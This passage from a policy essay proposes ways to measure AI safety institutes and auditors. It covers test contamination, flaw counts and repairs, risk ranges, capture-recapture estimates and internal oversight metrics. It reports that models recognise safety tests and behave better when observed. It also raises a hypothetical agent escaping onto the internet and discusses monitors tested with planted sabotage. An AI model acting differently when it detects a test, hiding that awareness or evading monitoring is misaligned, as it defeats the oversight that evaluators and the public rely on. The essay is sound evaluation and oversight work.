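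Outside verification worked well in the health service when the second source was independent. Hospitals reported in 2004–05 that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients said so in a survey. But an outside verifier may want something from the body it checks. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities where the government assigned outside firms to run air monitors. Measured pollution dropped around the time a city signed other contracts with its assigned firm, which suggests that some cities may have been buying better readings.

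### Developers and models that know the test

AI developers can train a model on the questions in a well-known safety test, or on close copies of them. This may make the model safer, because a model that learns to refuse 200 dangerous requests may also refuse others like them. An institute can measure how far the improvement carries over by writing 400 requests, publishing a random 200 and keeping the rest secret. If a model later refuses 95% of the published requests and 80% of the secret ones, preparation for the published test inflated its score by an estimated 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

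Models that recognise a test while it is happening are harder to deal with. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn similar behaviour in training without its developer intending it. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that leading models often recognised safety tests, and that their written reasoning sometimes included remarks that a situation looked artificial. Some models behaved better when they recognised a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, some models misbehaved more.

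Safety scores can improve from one model to the next solely because the newer model recognises more of the tests as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 5% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 30% of the tests, its overall rate is 3.8%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 80% of the tests, the overall rate falls to 1.8%. An institute that published only the overall figure would report that misbehaviour had fallen by more than half.

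Evaluators should therefore report how often a model appeared to recognise the test, and give separate results for the runs where it didn't. Even those results are uncertain, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, and the tests it recognises may differ in other ways from those it doesn't. The recognition rate would also make a bad target, because a developer could lower it by training the model not to mention tests in its reasoning, which would hide the behaviour without changing it. The closest equivalent to Zou's satellite data is a random sample of real use, compared with tests of similar difficulty. If a model misbehaves more often in real use than in those tests, its test scores make it look safer than it is.

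An institute that depends on developers' goodwill has an incentive to choose measures it can meet without confronting them. If it counts models tested, an afternoon with a public chatbot counts as much as a month with a model's internal files, and is much easier to negotiate. It could weight its tests by difficulty, as OSHA did, but then it would be deciding how much its own work counts. A parliamentary committee or an auditor should fix the weights before the year starts, and the institute should publish the unweighted count too. It should also report which tests developers refused, as Transluce has promised to do at OpenAI.

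### Secret tests and public checking

Secret tests are harder to train for, but outsiders can't tell whether the tests are good or whether the institute scored a friendly developer generously. The tests can also lose their secrecy with use, because each time the institute sends questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read them. The institute therefore needs either a way to run the model elsewhere or a steady supply of new questions.

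As a compromise for public services, Bevan and Hood propose being open about the process in advance and about the details afterwards. An AI institute could publish its scoring rules before a test, together with a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. A year later it could release the questions, and anyone could check them against the fingerprint and rerun them on models that are still available. The delay would do the public little harm, because developers replace their models so quickly.

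Questions about biological weapons or working cyberattacks should stay secret permanently. For these, a second institute with the right security clearance could recheck a random sample and publish its own score. The second institute should not rely on the same developer for access to the next model, a requirement that would currently rule out most candidates.

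## A worked set of measures for an institute and an auditor

An oversight body could fit most of the measures it needs into a report of a few pages. The first example is an invented institute that spends a year looking for flaws in one developer's safeguards, and the second is an invented auditor. The figures for both are illustrative.

### From 40 reports to 12 lasting repairs

The institute reports 40 flaws. Before each report, the developer gives a third party a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about. The developer's own testers find 30 flaws that year, including 20 of the institute's 40.

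| Step | All flaws | Severe | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute reported them | 40 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| The developer had not found them itself | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| The developer then fixed them | 15 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| They were still closed on retest | 12 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

An activity count would give only the figure of 40. The institute has better grounds to claim credit for the 12 additional repairs that lasted. It should retest on the developer's next model and vary the original attack, because repairs often fail. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, researchers who tried AI-written patches on six known software flaws found that many didn't work, changed how the software behaved or introduced new flaws.

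Leaving out the 20 shared flaws may slightly understate the institute's effect, because the developer could have known about some of them for months and acted only when the report arrived. The institute can list any such flaws separately, with dates.

The two teams' lists also need a rule for what counts as the same flaw, and the third party should apply it. Anthropic had trouble with duplicates in Project Glasswing, in which it uses its models to find security flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its published totals in November 2026, mainly because many reported findings duplicated others.

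Glasswing is a rare public record of each step from finding a flaw to fixing it, though it concerns ordinary software rather than AI safeguards. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the flaws (12%) had been patched. The developer in the invented example fixed 75% of the additional flaws. It should do better than the open-source projects, because its paid staff repair their own product, while many of those projects depend on volunteers.

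Some Glasswing findings weren't additional either. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 that the software's maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, also describes a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another team had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

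### Weighting by severity

The institute's repair rate falls when flaws are weighted by severity. If a severe flaw scores 100 points, a moderate one 10 and a minor one 1, the 20 additional flaws total 470 points and the 12 with lasting repairs total 138. The weighted repair rate is 29%, compared with 60% unweighted, because the developer mostly fixed minor flaws. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, the rate is 40%. No set of weights is correct, so the institute should publish the number of flaws found and fixed in each severity category and let readers apply their own weights.

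The body that finds a flaw shouldn't make the final decision on how serious it is. Among the Glasswing findings for which Garrity could compare the ratings of Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may have reasons to play down a flaw. In a different group of 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, outside reviewers confirmed that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved the rating, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

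### From repairs to a range for risk

Severity scores still aren't risk. To estimate how much risk a lasting repair removed, the institute needs three more quantities:

risk reduced = chance that someone exploits the flaw × harm if they do × chance that nobody else would have closed it first

Data on ordinary software give some evidence of how likely a flaw is to be exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports confirmed attacks using 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for all flaws. The institute needs the chance of an attack if nobody had reported the flaw. The 1.3% figure is probably too low an estimate of that chance, because attacks can go unnoticed or come later, and because defenders could often install a patch.

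The evidence on discovery by others is thinner. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of valid security flaws in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, now reach its developers more than once. Attackers don't send in reports, so the true rate of rediscovery must be higher. Suppose the institute puts the chance that nobody else would have closed a given flaw at 30% to 70%, and uses these ranges for the rest:

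| Severity | Lasting repairs | Chance of exploitation in a year | Harm if exploited | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1 | 2–20% | £5m–£50m | £100,000–£10m |
| Moderate | 3 | 1–10% | £200,000–£2m | £6,000–£600,000 |
| Minor | 8 | 1–5% | £10,000–£50,000 | £800–£20,000 |

The expected harm adds up to between £107,000 and £10.6 million. Multiplying the lower figure by 30% and the higher one by 70% gives a risk reduction of £32,000 to £7.4 million. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest values, or all at their highest, at once. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the risk reduction is roughly £100,000 to £2.5 million, with a middle estimate of about £500,000. The errors may not be independent, since people who overestimate one of these quantities may overestimate the others.

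Even a range this wide helps with decisions. The single severe flaw accounts for more than 90% of the middle estimate. Three other severe flaws that the developer had missed are still unfixed, and fixing them would do far more good than finding another 40 minor ones.

The institute should keep catastrophes out of this total. If a flaw had a 1-in-100,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that cost £1 trillion, the expected loss would be £10 million, more than the rest of the total. Nobody could tell if that chance was ten times too high or too low. For such flaws, the institute should instead report how strong the safeguards are and how long each flaw went unfixed.

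### Subtracting costs and harms

Suppose that during one test an agent escapes onto the internet. It does no damage, but there was a 1-in-100 chance of £10 million in damage, so the expected harm is £100,000. The institute's net risk reduction is then between zero and £2.4 million.

The tests cost the institute £500,000, and the developer's staff spend £250,000 worth of time dealing with the reports. Tighter safeguards refuse some legitimate requests, which costs users another £50,000. The National Audit Office advises regulators to understand the costs they impose on the organisations they oversee, partly so that they can spot requirements that aren't worth their cost. Too many reports can also be a burden. Several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

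After subtracting these £800,000 costs, the year's result lies between a loss of £800,000 and a gain of £1.6 million, with a middle estimate of a loss of about £400,000. If the developer had also closed the other three severe flaws for good, at little extra cost, the middle estimate would be a gain of about £1 million. None of these figures includes the institute's effect on catastrophic risk, which may be the main reason it exists.

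### Estimating what both teams missed

The institute's 40 flaws and the developer's 30 also give an estimate of how many flaws neither found. This is the capture–recapture method that researchers use for unreported injuries:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams found 50 different flaws (40 + 30 − 20) out of an estimated 60, which leaves about 10 that neither team found. With numbers this small, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

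As with injuries, the estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. It also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Software engineers have applied the method to faults in programs and their design documents since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on documents that NASA professionals had inspected and whose faults were already known. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough and some missed a substantial share of the faults, so an estimate from only an institute and a developer may also be inaccurate.

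The estimate can be far too low when some flaws are harder to find than others, even if the teams work independently. Suppose there are 25 easy flaws and 200 hard ones. The institute finds 24 of the easy flaws and 8% of the hard ones, for a total of 40. The developer finds 20 of the easy flaws and 5% of the hard ones, for a total of 30. If the teams work independently, they should have about 20 flaws in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula again gives 60, but there are actually 225 flaws, 175 of which neither team found.

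Differences in difficulty this large are plausible. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Snyk, a company that sells security scanners, ran the same AI reviews of the same code five times. Of 161 findings that weren't on its scanner's reference list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Some of the 80 were probably false alarms, but the spread was similar for flaws on the list. One model found every flaw that let an attacker slip commands into a database, but only 8% of the places where the code lacked limits on resource use.

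The formula also underestimates the total when both teams leave the same areas untested. If neither tests requests in Swahili, a hundred flaws that appear only in Swahili add nothing to either list, and the estimate stays at 60. Two teams that use the same AI model to search for flaws are likely to share many blind spots. If the teams instead divide the work, so that one tests cyberattacks and the other biology, they will find few of the same flaws and the formula will overestimate the total. An overlap of 5 would give an estimate of 240 even if there were far fewer flaws.

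These errors don't show in the result. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used three overlapping logs to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from all of them. On a working system whose logging software was repeatedly interrupted, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. In a simulation, Theodoro then raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that one of the logs couldn't record. The range contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider.

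An institute should therefore describe the 10 as a probable minimum, and only if the teams searched the same areas. It could improve the estimate by adding at least two more teams with different tools. It should also say which languages, products and kinds of attack nobody tested.

### Who holds the figures and who should check them

| Measure | Who holds the data | Access or law needed | How often to report | Who should verify it |
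|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional flaws | Institute and developer | Sealed lists, by agreement or under a power to demand documents like the EU AI Office's | Every six months | The third party with the lists |
| Fixed and lasting repairs | Institute and developer | The repaired model and its successor; ordinary accounts are enough after release | Every three months | A second institute, retesting a random sample |
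| Severity | Institute and developer | Permission to show attacks to outside assessors | Every six months | Assessors who don't know which team found the flaw |
| Flaws both teams missed | The third party | Both complete lists | Yearly | An outside statistician |
| Risk reduced | Institute, police, insurers and cybersecurity agencies | Agreements to share data on misuse | Yearly, as a range | A panel whose past forecasts someone has scored |
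| Costs and harms | Institute, developer and anyone an incident affects | A survey of developers, and a duty on the institute to report its own incidents | Yearly, but incidents at once | The national audit office, with outside investigators for incidents |

In Britain, the National Audit Office is the obvious body to check the whole report. It has legal authority to examine how effectively government departments and the bodies they fund use their resources, and AISI is part of a department. Its auditors could trace a sample of findings through the records and check whether the institute changed a definition during the year. They would need help to repeat an attack on a frontier model, so the second institute should do the retests.

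Outsiders can do some checking for free if the institute publishes a separate entry for each finding. Garrity compared two parts of Anthropic's website and found 421 patched flaws on the summary page but only 202 in the detailed record. VulnCheck sells competing information about software flaws, so it has an interest in the comparison, but anyone could repeat it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it wouldn't release.

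### The same exercise for an auditor

The invented auditor examines 120 safety controls at several developers in a year. It passes 96 and flags 24. A second team, which the auditor doesn't choose, then back-checks all 24 flags and 30 randomly chosen passes.

| Measure | Result | Data and access | How often to report | Who should verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty controls passed | 3 of 30 | Auditor's working papers, and a contract that lets the second team in | Yearly | The second team |
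| Flags confirmed | 18 of 24 | The same | Yearly | The second team |
| Lasting repairs | 9 of 18 | Developer's systems, and a right to return after six months | Six months after each audit | The second team, on a random sample |
| Requests for access refused | 5 of 40 | Auditor's request log, and a right to publish refusals | With every audit | The developer, which can dispute the list |
| Income from the largest client | 45% | Auditor's accounts | Yearly | The auditor's own financial auditor |

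If 3 of the 30 back-checked passes were wrong, about 10 of all 96 passes probably were. Adding the 18 confirmed flags gives 28 faulty controls. The auditor passed 10 of these, a false assurance rate of about 35%. With only 30 back-checks, the true rate could be from about 15% to 55%. A client or regulator would still learn more from that wide range than from the number of audits the firm completed.

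The measures should also include the costs and harms of an auditor's work. The fee and the client's staff time are easy to record. The harm from a wrong pass, which may persuade a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back, is harder to estimate. The auditor should at least report any such case that comes to light.

### Measuring oversight inside AI companies

Much of the oversight that matters happens inside AI developers, where AI does a growing share of the research and employees are supposed to check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of this change, several of which concern oversight. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

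One proposal resembles a back-check on a company's own reviewers. The company would randomly sample AI-written code and analyses, record how closely people reviewed each item, and count the defects found later. If reviewers caught 60 defects in the sample and another 15 were found after the work was in use, the reviewers missed at least 20%. Chan and colleagues think this takes the most work to collect of all their oversight measures, partly because people and AI often write things together.

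They also suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed environment and recording how often the company's monitoring catches it. This would measure whether the monitoring can work, but not how often AI systems attempt sabotage on their own. To measure that, companies would count real incidents, though the count would leave out undetected attempts.

It would be easier for a company to start by listing the actions its AI systems may take without human approval and surveying staff on AI's part in major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run. Companies may not want to publish the survey results or the incident count. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for both, possibly releasing only industry-wide totals. Those totals would be enough to reveal a trend, but a regulator would need to know which company was involved in order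 to act.

An outside institute could use these figures as intermediate outcomes. If a developer's monitoring caught 50% of planted sabotage before the institute's visit and 80% afterwards, the visit may have helped, though this would need the same care as any other before-and-after comparison.

### Four objections

An institute can count additional, fixed and lasting flaws from its own log and the sealed lists, even though the field is new. Anthropic published figures for each step of Glasswing within seven weeks of announcing the project. The risk estimate is harder because there is no established rate at which criminals exploit flaws in AI safeguards. Better Regulation Victoria's *Towards Best Practice Monitoring and Reporting Practice Note* (2025), guidance for regulators in the Australian state, recommends improving measures in stages and admitting gaps in the data. An institute could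 publish the counts in its first year and add the risk range in its second.

The numbers will also be small. The 20 additional flaws are all of that year's, so the count of 12 lasting repairs has no margin of error as a description of the year. If the 60% repair rate is used to predict how the developer will respond in future, its margin of error is about 21 percentage points. If five institutes with similar results used the same definitions and pooled their figures, the margin would fall to about 10 points. Even the pooled figures won't include enough severe flaws for a reliable rate, so the institute should describe what happened to each severe flaw, leaving out the method of attack.

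The objection that disclosure helps attackers is stronger. Bagnall points out that AI makes it easier to work out an attack from a patch or an announcement. Even a total can give attackers a hint if it shows that a named developer has three severe unfixed flaws. To reduce this risk, the institute can combine developers' totals or delay publication. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each Glasswing finding and releases the details only after the time allowed for a fix has passed. Readers can then confirm that nobody altered the record in the meantime, but not that the flaw was real.

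Secrecy also protects people less than it might seem. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that attackers now exploit software flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists, so in many cases they don't need an announcement. The convention in software is to wait about 90 days before publishing a flaw. An AI developer can repair a model on its own servers for every user at once, so a shorter wait might be enough. No repair can reach every copy of a model that people have already downloaded, so the details of a flaw in it may have to stay secret permanently.

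Finally, ministers might use weak early results to cut the institute's funding, and no choice of measure can prevent that. They could cite a middle estimate that shows a loss of £400,000, even if the range also includes a large gain. The institute can reduce the danger by agreeing with its parliamentary committee, before the year starts, on how to interpret a poor result. For example, three unfixed severe flaws would support stronger powers if the developer had refused to fix them, but would support changing how the institute works if its reports had been too vague to act on. Cutting the budget would make sense if the institute had good access and responsive developers, and still found almost nothing that the developers would have missed.
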